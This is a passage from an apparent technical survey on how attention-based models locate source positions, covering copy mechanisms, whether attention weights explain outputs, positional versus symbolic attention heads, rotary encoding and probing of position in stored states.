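Other models use an explicit decision to copy several words instead of soft gates. *Sequential Copying Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes a summariser, SeqCopyNet, that can select the first and last word of a source span and copy everything between them. About 28% of the summary words in its training data belonged to copied spans of more than one word. The paper reports that models that copy one word at a time sometimes miss part of a phrase. SeqCopyNet copied the title and full name of Guyana's president Cheddi Jagan from an article about his death, while a word-by-word model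 left out "Cheddi".

SeqCopyNet copies the words of a span in order, so it does not need to find each next word within the span. Gu and colleagues treated correctly ordered runs of unknown words as their best evidence that CopyNet tracks position, but SeqCopyNet would produce that order automatically within a span. It chooses the span's two ends with ordinary additive attention over the encoder's states. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether this choice relied on a word's meaning, its neighbours or its position. The practical gain was small. On a test set with its rare words intact, SeqCopyNet's ROUGE-2 score was 24.9, compared with 24.4 for word-by-word copying.

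In *CopyNext*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2020) built a one-word forward step into their model. The model points to the first word of a span and can then produce a special symbol that copies the next source word, so each use of the symbol is certain to be a move of one place. They used the model to find names and similar expressions in text, including nested ones, and reported an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 86.7, compared with 83.5 for a version that had to point to every word separately. The built-in step was therefore more reliable than whatever method the second version had learned, though the comparison doesn't show what that method was.

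Here too, the model finds the start of a span by matching the decoder's state against the encoder's states. Singh and colleagues trained it to list the expressions in the order they begin, so the next start is never to the left of the previous one. The model could find the next start by looking for a word that resembles a name, by moving right from its last position, or by doing both.

A model may also fail to use a built-in operation. In *Copy That! Editing Sequences by Copying Spans*, Panthaplackel, Allamanis and Brockschmidt (2020) trained models to correct errors in computer code, which should leave most of the source unchanged. Their decoder could copy any span either in one action or one token at a time. When training rewarded any correct action at each step, the decoder mostly copied single tokens.

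They changed this by training on the total probability of all action sequences that produce the correct output. Copying longer spans then has an advantage because it requires fewer decisions. If each correct decision has a probability of 0.9, ten single-token copies have a combined probability of about 0.35, while one ten-token copy has 0.9. With the new objective, copies longer than one token averaged 9.6 tokens on short programs and 29.5 on longer ones. Accuracy on the longer programs rose from 2.5% to 8.0%. The architecture was the same under both objectives, so knowing which operations were available would not have been enough to predict which one the model used.

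### More recent designs

Researchers have continued to build position directly into attention. The 2024 speech synthesiser by Battenberg and colleagues computes its own position in the text, and the 2026 memory network by Faria and Candido Junior uses shifts and no content lookup. The position part is easier to identify in both than in ordinary attention, but neither has a gate that switches between content and position addressing.

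Tang and Xie suggested in 2026 that links like those in the Differentiable Neural Computer could help Transformers follow sequences of memories. Their argument is formal, and they did not train a model to test it. Standard Transformers still have no separate part for stepping through the source, so researchers studying how they read it have to start with the attention weights.

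## What attention weights show, and what reordering the source adds

Researchers usually display attention weights as a heatmap, a grid with a row for each output token and a column for each source token, in which stronger colours mean higher weights. A model that reads its source in order produces a diagonal line. The line shows where the model read at each step, but not how it chose that place. For example, a CopyNet that copied a span correctly would produce a diagonal whether it matched context, counted to the nth place or moved one place on from its last read.

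Heatmaps still contain more information than the output alone. In the "p a b q a b r" example from section 1, two-token matching would split the seventh read between q and r, and the heatmap would show the tie even if the decoder happened to write r. The second band of attention in the "Michael colored" recordings (section 3) was this kind of evidence. Weights can therefore show that a model confuses two places in the source, but when it doesn't confuse them, the weights don't show how it distinguished them.

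### How well the weights match what the output depends on

In 2019 researchers disputed whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks that classify texts, answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. The weights agreed only weakly with two other measures of a word's importance: how strongly the output responds to small changes in the word, and how much the output changes when the word is removed. Very different weights also often gave the same prediction. One network rated a film review as negative while attending strongly to the word "waste", and the rating did not change when the researchers moved the attention to "was". Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a second explanation does not refute the first. They also objected that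 Jain and Wallace had picked weights separately for each text, whereas a trained model computes all its weights with the same parameters. On some of the tasks, a network that gave every word equal weight did about as well as one with trained attention, so those tasks could not settle the question. On others, the trained weights improved a simpler network that saw each word in isolation, which suggests that the weights were not arbitrary. Neither paper tested encoder-decoder models.

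Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, tested how well cross-attention weights show which parts of the source a model relies on. They trained a model with 125 million parameters to transcribe English, and also used two larger models, with 474 and 878 million parameters, that transcribe and translate English and Italian. To make a saliency map, which shows how much each part of a recording mattered for each output token, they masked random parts of the sound 20,000 times and recorded how much the model's prediction changed. They made a second map in the same way by setting random encoder states to zero. They then measured how well each map correlated with the attention weights, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

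The table gives the correlations for attention averaged over all heads and layers.

| Task | Model size (millions) | With saliency of the sound | With saliency of the encoder states |
|---|---|---|---|
| English transcription | 125 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| English transcription | 474 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| English transcription | 878 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Italian transcription | 474 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Italian transcription | 878 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
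| English to Italian | 474 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| English to Italian | 878 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Italian to English | 474 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Italian to English | 878 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Single heads did worse. In the smallest model, no head had a correlation above 0.52 with the saliency of the sound, and two had slightly negative correlations. Attention averaged over the heads of the last layer had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.11 for the first layer. The heatmap of one head may therefore be a poor guide to what the model used.

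Squaring these correlations, the usual way to turn them into shares, gives the proportion of variance that a straight line accounts for. By that measure, attention accounts for roughly 24% to 40% of the variation in the saliency of the sound, and 27% to 57% for the encoder states. Papi and colleagues describe the unsquared correlations as percentages, so their reading that attention captures about half of the relevance of the input is too generous. The saliency maps are themselves estimates, so some of the mismatch between attention and saliency may come from errors in the maps.

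The agreement is better for encoder states because each state also contains information about the surrounding sound. A decoder that reads the state for frame 300 may be using information about the sound at frame 280. Even perfect agreement, however, would not show whether the decoder found a state by content or by position. Setting a state to zero removes both the information that helped the decoder find it and the information that the decoder took from it, so the saliency map shows only that the state mattered.

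Changing the weights is a more direct test of whether a model depends on them. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, ran a version of this test on translation from German, French and Arabic into English. They used eight methods on trained translation models to map which source words mattered for each word of the translation. They then trained new models from scratch with these maps built into their attention. They either combined a map with the attention scores, by adding, averaging or multiplying, or replaced the scores with the map.

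In cross-attention, most versions translated worse than the baseline, a model without a map. The largest losses came from replacing the scores with the older model's average attention, which lowered BLEU from 25.8 to 15.7 for German, from 27.0 to 16.6 for French and from 40.7 to 13.7 for Arabic. A few versions beat the baseline, by up to 4.7 points. In the encoder's self-attention, the same kinds of maps mostly helped, sometimes by more than 25 points. But the researchers had computed these maps from the correct translation, so the maps could pass on information about it.

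Nourbakhsh and colleagues tentatively suggest that the harm in cross-attention comes from a mismatch in timing. Each row of the map belongs to a particular word of the reference translation, so if the new model produces a different wording, the fixed rows no longer match its output. Another possible cause is that their maps contain only values between 0 and 1. If one source word out of 30 has a score of 1 and the others have 0, the softmax gives it a weight of only $e/(e+29)$, or about 0.09, so a model with replaced scores can hardly focus on any one word. Neither explanation is complete, because for Arabic, two of the other methods produced maps with the same range and the same fixed rows that reduced performance by only 0.8 and 1.7 points when they replaced the scores.

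These models were newly trained with the maps in place, so the losses don't measure how much an already trained model depends on its own weights. They suggest that translation gets worse when a decoder can't freely select what it reads, but they don't show how it makes that selection.

### Separating a key from its place

In a single input, each token has one position, so a high attention weight on a token is also a high weight on its position. Reordering the tokens separates the two. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to define what it means for an attention head to behave positionally or symbolically.

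Take a fixed query at the end of a sequence, and let $L(x_j, j)$ be the score that the head gives to the vector $x_j$ at place $j$, before the softmax. Let $\pi$ be any reordering of the earlier places. The head acts positionally on this input if the scores stay with the places when the vectors move:

$$L(x_{\pi(j)}, j) = L(x_j, j)$$

It acts symbolically if the scores travel with the vectors:

$$L(x_j, \pi(j)) = L(x_j, j)$$

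Each equation must hold for every place and every reordering. The definitions apply to a head on a particular input, so the same head can be positional on one text and symbolic on another. "Symbolic" means roughly what earlier sections called content-based, and it is ambiguous in the same way, because the vector may itself contain information about position.

A head can satisfy both definitions only if it gives every earlier place the same score. Urrutia and colleagues proved a version of this for heads that come close to both. Let $C_{\text{pos}}$ be the average squared change in score when the vector at a place changes, and $C_{\text{sym}}$ the average squared change when a vector moves to another place, with both averages taken over all places and reorderings. Then the variance of the original scores $\lambda$ satisfies

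$$\mathrm{Var}(\lambda) \leq C_{\text{pos}} + C_{\text{sym}}$$

For example, suppose there are only two tokens, A in position one with a score of 4 and B in position two with a score of 0. The mean is 2 and the variance is 4. The table shows three heads that give these scores but respond differently when A and B swap positions.

| Head | Score of B at place one | Score of A at place two | $C_{\text{pos}}$ | $C_{\text{sym}}$ | Sum |
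|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Symbolic | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Halfway | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

For the positional head, A's score falls by 4 when A and B swap places, and B's rises by 4. The other reordering leaves both in place, so the average squared change over the four cases is $(0 + 0 + 16 + 16)/4 = 8$. Whatever the two new scores are, the sum is at least 4, which is the variance. A head that distinguishes A from B must therefore be sensitive to the vectors, the places or both.

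The proof goes from A at place one to B at place two in two steps. The first step replaces A with B at place one, which changes only the vector. The second moves B to place two, which changes only the place. If neither step changes the score much, the scores for A at place one and B at place two must be close.

### Heads in Gemma, Qwen and Llama

Few heads in a trained model fit either definition exactly, so Urrutia and colleagues developed two scores that measure how close a head comes to each. They divide the input into blocks, average the attention weights within each block, and then swap two blocks. Suppose the two blocks had average weights of 0.30 and 0.02 before the swap. The head has behaved positionally if each place keeps its average after the swap, and symbolically if the averages move with the blocks.

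The positional score is the cosine similarity between the pair of weights after the swap and the pair before it. The symbolic score compares the pair after the swap with the original pair in reverse order. In this example, the positional head has a positional score of 1 and a symbolic score of 0.13, and the symbolic head has the opposite scores. The researchers average each score over many swaps, giving more influence to swaps between blocks with very different weights.

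High values on both scores are harder to interpret because they can come from flat attention or from a mixture of the two behaviours. A head with equal weights everywhere scores 1 on both. A head that has 0.16 at each place after the swap scores about 0.75 on both, although its original weights were far from equal. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at the weights themselves.

The test used lists of 256 names and colours, with lines such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person's favourite colour. A model could answer by matching the name or by using the line's position. The researchers swapped nine evenly spaced lines with one another and scored every attention head of five language models: Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, two small Qwen 2 models and two small Llama 3.2 models.

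In Gemma, heads in early layers tended to be positional and those in late layers symbolic. Heads that scored high on one measure tended to score low on the other, as the theorem suggests. Symbolic behaviour was most common when the answer to the question was in the first line, and gradually gave way to positional behaviour as the answer moved towards the end of the list. Calling a whole model positional or symbolic would hide this variation.

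The scores were closely connected to rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed. In Gemma, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token and the slowest by about 0.0001. Over 1,000 tokens, the slowest pair turns by 0.1 radians, so its contribution to the score hardly depends on distance and can be used to match content. Faster pairs make the score change noticeably from one position to the next. In *Round and round we go!*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) had already found that particular heads in a Gemma model used fast rotations for positional patterns, and had linked slow rotations to meaning.

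Urrutia and colleagues scored each pair of numbers separately and found this division throughout the models. Slow pairs behaved symbolically, while moderately fast ones behaved positionally. The fastest pairs often scored high on both measures, which the researchers attributed to nearly uniform attention. The averaging may also explain part of this, because the fastest pair completes a full turn in just over six tokens, about the length of one line in the list, so its ups and downs would largely cancel out within a block.

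To test whether rotation speed causes the difference, they trained very small Transformers with one layer, one head and a single speed. In one task, the input was a row of symbols followed by a number, and the model had to return the symbol at that place. A symbolic head cannot do this, because it gives the same answer when two symbols trade places, even if the swap changes the correct answer. In the other task, the model had to find a given symbol and return the number attached to it, wherever the symbol stood. The models learned the first task only with relatively fast rotation and the second only with slow rotation. This is good evidence that the available speeds limit the strategies a head can learn.

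In a third task, the model had to give the number attached to the last occurrence of a repeated symbol. The head must use content to find the symbol and position to choose between its occurrences, and the researchers proved that a simple head that solves this task can be neither purely positional nor purely symbolic. Models with a single speed failed, but those with two speeds succeeded if one was zero and the other was not too fast. The successful models are a small example of hybrid addressing within one attention score.

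### How the two kinds of head develop

In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) tracked these scores while training a 12-layer Transformer with one rotary attention head per layer. They trained it separately on two tasks with the same structure.

In the number task, the last token gives the number of places to move back, and the model repeats this with each number it lands on until it reaches a letter. Given "k m r t 4 1 2", it moves back two places from the 2, lands on the 4, moves back four more and returns k. In the letter task, each token is a pair, and its second half matches the first half of the pair to visit next. Given "k4 r2 mk gm", the model goes from gm to mk, then to k4, and returns k4. The inputs had 17 tokens and required one to four hops.

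At the start of training, attention was nearly uniform, so both scores were high for every head. The scores then separated, and accuracy reached its maximum only once the heads had become "pure", with one score high and the other low. In the number task, positional heads in the early layers carried out the hops, and symbolic heads in later layers passed the answer along. In the letter task, all the heads became symbolic. The model learned the number task one hop at a time as more positional heads appeared, but it learned all the hop counts of the letter task at almost the same time, when the symbolic head in the last layer formed.

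The rotation speeds fit this pattern. The average speed in the number model was between 0.87 and 1 radian per token in the first four layers and about 0.005 from the sixth layer on. No layer of the letter model averaged more than 0.09. The timing doesn't prove that pure heads cause high accuracy, since both could result from the same changes in training. But the researchers also traced the hops through the attention patterns on inputs that the model solved correctly.

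They then lengthened the inputs by adding symbols before the part that contained the answer. Neither task required the model to look at these symbols. The model still scored above 90% on the letter task at 850 tokens, about 50 times the original length, but it could barely handle longer inputs on the number task.

A head that uses fast rotation to look back a fixed distance has trouble with long inputs because rotations repeat. At 0.8 radians per token, a token eight places beyond the correct one is rotated a further 6.4 radians, slightly more than a full circle. If the correct token scores 1, this one scores 0.993, and a token 55 places beyond scores 0.9998. Urrutia and colleagues proved that in the positional head they constructed, the gap between the two highest scores is at most $2\pi^2/n^2$ for an input of length $n$. At 100 tokens that is 0.002. For their symbolic head, with the slow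 rotation found in one layer of the trained letter model, the corresponding limit is about 0.13. Both constructions use a single rotation speed, so the exact limits don't apply to trained heads, which combine many speeds.

They also gave one-hop versions of the tasks to three large language models with step-by-step reasoning turned off. The table shows accuracy by input length in tokens.

| Task | Model | 16 | 32 | 100 | 300 |
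|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | GPT 5.4 | 87% | 45% | 8% | 6% |
| Number | GPT 5.5 | 56% | 23% | 7% | 4% |
| Number | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 34% | 15% | 6% | 5% |
| Letter | GPT 5.4 | 98% | 99% | 85% | 40% |
| Letter | GPT 5.5 | 95% | 96% | 66% | 50% |
| Letter | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 89% | 88% | 86% | 80% |

The gap is large, but it is only weak evidence about attention heads. The researchers had no access to the models' heads, and the models might count badly for other reasons. The researchers also selected models that scored at least 85% on the letter task at 16 tokens but set no such condition for the number task. Two of the three models were already poor at the number task at that length.

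### Applying the test to cross-attention

All these scores come from decoder-only models with rotary encoding, in which a key's score can change when its position changes. Ordinary cross-attention has no position term in its score. In the original Transformer and in the speech models of Papi and colleagues, the key depends only on the stored encoder state. Urrutia and colleagues point out that a head without position encoding acts symbolically on every input. If a researcher permuted the finished encoder states, every ordinary cross-attention head would look symbolic, including one that reads purely by position.

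The seven-token model in section 1, whose query matched the code for place seven, is such a case. Swapping the finished states at places one and seven moves the state with that code to first place, along with its weight of 0.96. The head therefore gets a symbolic score of 1 and a positional score of about 0.01, although it ignores the tokens.

Permuting the finished states would not change the output either. A weighted average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so each read returns the same vector. The same is true of CopyNet, as long as each source word moves with its state, because neither its copy score nor either of its two reads includes a position term. The permutation could be informative only in designs with a position term, such as the location-aware attention of Chorowski and colleagues.

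To test ordinary cross-attention, a researcher has to reorder the source tokens before the encoder processes them, so that the encoder gives each token the code for its new place. When p and r are swapped this way, the example head still reads place seven, which now holds p, and its scores reverse to 1 for positional and 0.01 for symbolic.

It is not entirely clear which of these two procedures produced the published scores. The formal definitions permute the vectors that enter a head, but the 2025 experiments "generate alternative inputs" by exchanging lines of the list, which suggests that Urrutia and colleagues reordered the prompt and ran the model again. The 2026 paper refers informally to permuting input tokens but defines the scores in terms of key vectors. The choice affects the results even in decoder-only models, because the vectors in later layers can contain traces of position,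 as Ruscio and colleagues found. Permuting those vectors, unlike reordering the prompt, would move the traces with them, so a late head that used the traces could be mistaken for a symbolic one.

Reordering the source has its own drawback because it changes the context of the tokens. Suppose the decoder has written "p a b q a b", and the researcher keeps these tokens fixed while changing the source from "p a b q a b r". The table shows where three different heads, which all originally read place seven, would read next.

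| What the head looks for | Finished states one and seven exchanged | Source "r a b q a b p" | Source "q a b r p a b" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code for place seven | Place one | Place seven | Place seven |
| The token r | Place one | Place one | Place four |
| The state that follows "q a b" | Place one | Place seven | Place four |

Swapping the finished states cannot separate these heads. Swapping only p and r before encoding makes the context matcher look positional, because "q a b" stays in place and the matcher still reads the position after it. Moving "q a b r" as a unit makes the matcher look symbolic, like the head that searches for r. A researcher needs both reordered sources to tell the three heads apart.

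Even then, some rules can't be told apart. A head that reads three places after the q would give the same answers as the context matcher in every column. So would a decoder that reads one place after its previous read, if that read had correctly found the b after "q a". Separating these rules requires repeated fragments, like those in sections 2 and 4. The swaps can show that a head doesn't depend on absolute position, but a score that moves with a fragment may still involve counting places within it.

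Reordering the source can also disturb more than the addressing. A reordered sentence may be ungrammatical, and its encoder states may be unlike any in training. In speech, joining pieces of a recording in a new order can create audible seams, which a model might use as landmarks, as the recogniser of Swietojanski and colleagues used segment edges. When the decoder must copy or translate the source in order, the fixed output also no longer matches the reordered source. A list of unrelated facts, like the names and colours, avoids most of these problems because each line keeps its wording when it moves and the correct answer stays the same.

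## What the stored states contain: measuring position in the memory

Ordinary cross-attention has no position term in its score, so a decoder can read by position only if the stored states encode their positions. Researchers can test the states for this information directly. Its absence would rule out position-based addressing, but the decoder may not use it even if it is present.

### Probes and their controls

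The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier or regression that researchers train on a model's states without changing the model. To test for position, they record the states for many sources and fit a formula that predicts each state's place, such as

$$\hat{j} = w^\top h_j + b$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned. They then check its predictions on new sources.

A probe can succeed without finding a position code. In English, "however" often comes early in a sentence and a full stop comes last, so a probe could predict many positions from the words alone. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with grammatical categories. Many words belong almost exclusively to one category, so a probe that seems to find the category may only be recognising the word. The paper also reviews two remedies. Control tasks check whether the probe is learning the task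 by itself instead of finding something in the states, and conditional probing accounts for what a known property, such as the word's identity, already reveals.

A simple control when probing for position is to train and test the probe on different tokens. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) reports probes trained on sequences of the digits 5 to 9 and tested only on the digits 0 to 4, so memorising digits could not help. In almost every layer, in both trained and untrained models, the best predictor of a vector's position was its cosine similarity to the vector at the last position. Each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at position 51 draws on the same tokens as the one at position 50, plus one more, which makes neighbouring vectors similar. Position information can therefore arise from the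 architecture alone, so a probe's score is more informative when compared with its score on an untrained network.

Scores for different properties are also hard to compare. In the speech model wav2vec2, Shen and colleagues' probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the phoneme with 70.3%, but this doesn't show that the speaker accounts for more of the state. They therefore reversed the procedure, rebuilding the states from known features. They removed one group of features at a time and measured how much more of the variance went unexplained. The same method could compare states rebuilt from tokens alone with states rebuilt from tokens and their positions. Shen and colleagues did include each word's position in the sentence, but only as one of several grammatical features, so their results don't isolate its contribution.

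Measuring position in a model's stored states is still observation, as Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*. They point out that some models fail at a task even though their states contain the information needed for it. To show that a decoder uses position, a researcher has to change or replace what the decoder receives.

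### Rebuilding an encoding from tokens and places

In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) examined position in the memory of recurrent encoder-decoders that copied strings of up to six digits. The encoder compressed each string into a single vector, so the decoder had no sequence of states to search, but it still had to recover the digits in the right order.

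Their hypothesis was that the vector is a sum of bindings, each of which joins a digit to its role in the string. If $f_i$ is the vector for the $i$-th digit and $r_i$ the vector for its role, the approximate encoding is

$$\hat{E} = M\,\mathrm{flatten}\Big(\sum_i r_i \otimes f_i\Big)$$

The operation $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a table. Flattening turns the summed table into a list, and the learned matrix $M$ maps it to a vector of the right size. The summed table preserves order. If the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, multiplying the table by the vector for second place cancels every other binding and leaves the second digit. A decoder could therefore read by absolute position even from a single vector.

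McCoy and colleagues tried six definitions of a digit's role. The first counts from the left, so the first 1 in "3 1 1 6" is second. The second counts from the right, which makes the same digit third, and the third uses both positions. The fourth uses the digit's neighbours, here 3 and 1. The fifth uses its place in a branching tree, and the sixth gives every digit the same role, which discards order. For each definition, they fitted the formula to the trained encoder's vectors, then gave the formula's output to the original decoder in place of the encoder's, with no further training. The table shows how often the decoder still gave the correct output, averaged over five networks for each task. Interleaving means taking digits alternately from the two ends.

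| Role scheme | Copy | Reverse | Interleave | Sort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place from the left | 87% | 6% | 27% | 90% |
| Place from the right | 11% | 99% | 18% | 90% |
| Both places | 99% | 100% | 99% | 92% |
| Neighbouring digits | 28% | 18% | 63% | 88% |
| Place in a tree | 25% | 20% | 36% | 89% |
| Same role for all | 0% | 0% | 0% | 89% |

The networks that copied seem to have stored positions counted mainly from the left, and those that reversed, from the right, which in each case is the end where the output begins. Sorting doesn't depend on the original order, and for that task a formula that ignored order fit about as well as the others. The scheme that counts from both ends includes each single count as a special case, so it should fit at least as well as either. But it fit the copying networks better than the other schemes did, which suggests that those networks also stored something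 about the distance to the right-hand end, perhaps for stopping at the right point.

The row for neighbouring digits is the most relevant to context matching. Fewer than about one in ten strings of six random digits contain the same pair twice, so a record of each digit's neighbours would nearly always be enough to recover the string's order. But the copying decoder failed on most of the encodings built from such records, which is good evidence that its encoder had not stored order in that form.

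This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because a probe uses its own weights to extract a property that the decoder may not use. In this test, the decoder received only digits bound to positions and still wrote the right string, so it didn't need whatever the formula left out. The test doesn't show how the decoder got from one digit to the next, because it replaced the whole encoding at once.

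The method also depends on someone thinking of the right roles. When both the encoder and the decoder ran in two directions, no role scheme fitted well. Those networks copied only 83% of strings correctly, so they may not have had a reliable code for order. McCoy and colleagues also paired different encoders with different decoders, and found that the decoder largely determined which roles the network learned, and therefore how the encoder stored position.

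### Places measured from a landmark

Soulos and colleagues used a second network to learn the roles. They tested this method on a recurrent encoder-decoder trained on SCAN, the task in section 5 of translating commands into actions, where the model was 98.5% accurate. With up to 50 learned roles, the rebuilt encodings gave the correct output 94.8% of the time. With hand-made roles, the figure was 6.7% for counting from the left, 10.7% for counting from both ends, and 44% for neighbouring words, the best hand-made scheme.

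Most of the learned roles were positions within a part of the command. In "jump left after walk twice", the word "left" has the role for the last word before "after", and "twice" has the role for the last word of the second part. Other roles marked whether the command contained "and" or "after". Soulos and colleagues wrote rules for assigning the roles, and these rules exactly predicted the roles the network assigned for 98.7% of the test commands.

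The encoder stored position relative to a word it had to recognise, similar to how CopyNet might count from the last known word. A researcher who tested only positions counted from the two ends of the sequence would have found almost nothing and might have concluded that the encoding had no positional structure.

They also edited single bindings. For example, they subtracted the binding for "opposite" from the encoding of "jump opposite left" and added one for "around", updating other roles where their rules required it. The decoder should then alternate turns and jumps instead of turning twice and jumping once. Edits like this usually had the expected effect, even when several were made in a row. Replacing the whole encoding could not show whether the decoder used the individual bindings, but these results make it much more likely that it did.

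### Position stored as magnitude

All these methods assume that a position corresponds to a direction in the state, or a set of directions. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found networks that violate this assumption. They trained recurrent networks with 48 to 1,024 units to read up to nine random tokens, from a set of 30, and then repeat them. Even the smallest network repeated 95% of sequences perfectly. As in McCoy and colleagues' networks, a single state had to hold the whole sequence.

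Csordás and colleagues first guessed that each place had its own subspace, a set of directions reserved for the token at that place. They learned a rotation of the state, assigned the rotated dimensions to places, and tested the result with interchange interventions. Suppose the network reads "x d y c" in one run and "b q a r" in another. If the researchers copy the subspaces for places one and three from the second run into the first, the network should output "b d a c". The intervention worked in the largest networks but failed completely in the smallest.

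Their next guess was that the network stores each pair of neighbouring tokens in its own subspace. This would suit context matching, because the network could find the pair that starts with the token it has just written and write the second token. Pairs explained the 256-unit networks well and the 128-unit networks partly. Pairs can't be the whole explanation, because the networks also repeated sequences in which a token occurred twice, where a single token can match two pairs.

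In the smallest networks, the researchers noticed that the gates controlling how much of each new token enters the state closed gradually, and all together, as the sequence went on. This suggested that a token's place was encoded in its strength. They built a toy model that works this way, in which each token enters at 0.4 times the strength of the one before. For the sequence "b d b", the state is

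$$h = x_b + 0.4\,x_d + 0.16\,x_b = 1.16\,x_b + 0.4\,x_d$$

The decoder writes the strongest token, b, and subtracts it at full strength, which leaves $0.4\,x_d + 0.16\,x_b$. Now d is the strongest, so the decoder writes and subtracts it, leaving only the last b. The weights of all the later tokens add up to less than 0.67 of the current token's weight, so the current token is still the strongest even if the later ones are all the same.

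To test this in the trained networks, Csordás and colleagues learned one vector $E$ for each token and a scale $s_j$ for each place. To change the token at place $j$ from $a$ to $b$, they altered the state to

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (E_b - E_a), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^j + \beta j + c$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors number by number, and $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $c$ are learned. The same two token vectors serve for every place, and only the scale changes. The table shows how often each intervention produced exactly the intended sequence, and how often two kinds of probe recovered the whole sequence from the state.

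| Test | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention: a subspace for each place | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Intervention: a subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Intervention: scaled token vectors | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |
| Linear probe | 1% | 1% | 31% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Probe that subtracts one token at a time | 92% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

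The intervention's accuracy was only 21% when the researchers fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, which prevented it from learning how strength changes with position. Its success therefore depended on using the correct scale.

A search for directions would have missed this code. In a network with 64 units, a linear probe recovered 1% of the sequences and a small non-linear probe 4%, although the network repeated 97% of them correctly. No direction stands for "second place", because every direction mixes tokens from several places at different strengths. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks of the same size that did not receive their own output while repeating, and so could not subtract each token after writing it. In those, the linear probe recovered 89% of sequences and the intervention on pairs worked 95% of the time, so the earlier failure was not due to small networks being hard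 to probe.

A magnitude code also forces the decoder to read the tokens in order. It can't read the fifth token directly, because four stronger ones mask it. It doesn't need a counter, because the next token is always the strongest one left.

The scaled vectors also worked on the largest networks, even though those had a separate subspace for each place. Csordás and colleagues think this is because all the networks close their gates in the order of the sequence, a pattern that a learned scale can imitate fairly well. A successful intervention can therefore fit more than one description of the same network. The evidence for a magnitude code is stronger in the smallest networks, because both of the alternatives failed there. It is unknown whether encoders with a separate state for every token ever use a magnitude code. It would be less useful in those encoders, since they don't have to fit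 a whole sequence into one vector.

### Position in Transformer states

Transformers usually start from explicit position codes, so finding position in their states is less surprising. How much of it survives to the last layer, which the decoder reads, is harder to say. *Speaking Clearly* (2025) provides some indirect evidence from the encoder of Whisper, the speech recogniser in section 3. Removing the position codes reduced a measure of how far a middle layer's self-attention kept to the diagonal from 0.031 to 0.005, and attention spread to repeated segments of the recording. Speech rebuilt from the encoder's final states also became clearer, and its intelligibility score rose from 0.82 to 0.94. The codes evidently affect the states through to the end of the encoder, but a change in sound quality doesn't show how precisely those states mark position.

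Researchers have measured position more directly in language models. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) found five attention heads in the early layers of GPT-2 small that write a token's absolute position into the states. They subtracted each head's average output for a word from its output for each occurrence of that word, so that the word's identity could not explain what was left. A smooth function of the token's position accounted for 90% to 99% of the remaining variance. A fixed linear transformation of the position codes that GPT-2 adds to its input accounted for 61% to 67%.

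A tag of relative position could look similar, so Adler and colleagues also measured how far back each head was attending. One head attended to tokens anywhere from 0 to 161 places back. This distance explained 26% of the variance in its output, while absolute position explained 66%, and distance added nothing once absolute position was in the formula. Three of the other heads attended almost entirely to the marker at the start of the text, which supplies the same vector every time. Their output still varied because the amount of attention on the marker changed smoothly with position. The paper's main text describes the tag as the position of the token a head attends to, but these three heads must be writing the position of the token they are updating.

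Removing the tags from the five heads' outputs raised the model's loss by 0.0117 nats, or about 1.2% in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are. Removing the same directions from other heads in layer 1 raised the loss by 0.0003 nats, and removing random directions raised it by 0.0011. The original position codes were still in the states, so later layers must have relied on the new tags. Attention changed most in the layer 2 heads, which suggests that the tags helped determine where those heads attended. The effect on prediction was small overall and largest inside numbers.

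The ablation was necessary because a probe can decode position from the output of a head that writes no tag. In one such head, a probe explained 56% of the variance in position, but at most 4% of the variation in the head's output came from GPT-2's position codes. In the heads that attended to the start marker, the strength of a tag indicated little about position, unlike in the small recurrent networks. Position corresponded to a point on a curve, so a search for directions could find it.

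Adler and colleagues found no such group of heads in Gemma 2, whose rotary encoding keeps absolute position out of the values that heads pass on. Rotary models can still have the fainter traces of position that Ruscio and colleagues measured. In Llama, the traces were about as strong on random tokens as on ordinary text, so they didn't come from typical word order. Replacing the start marker's vector removed 40% of the position signal in the states at the earliest positions, so some of that signal came from the marker.

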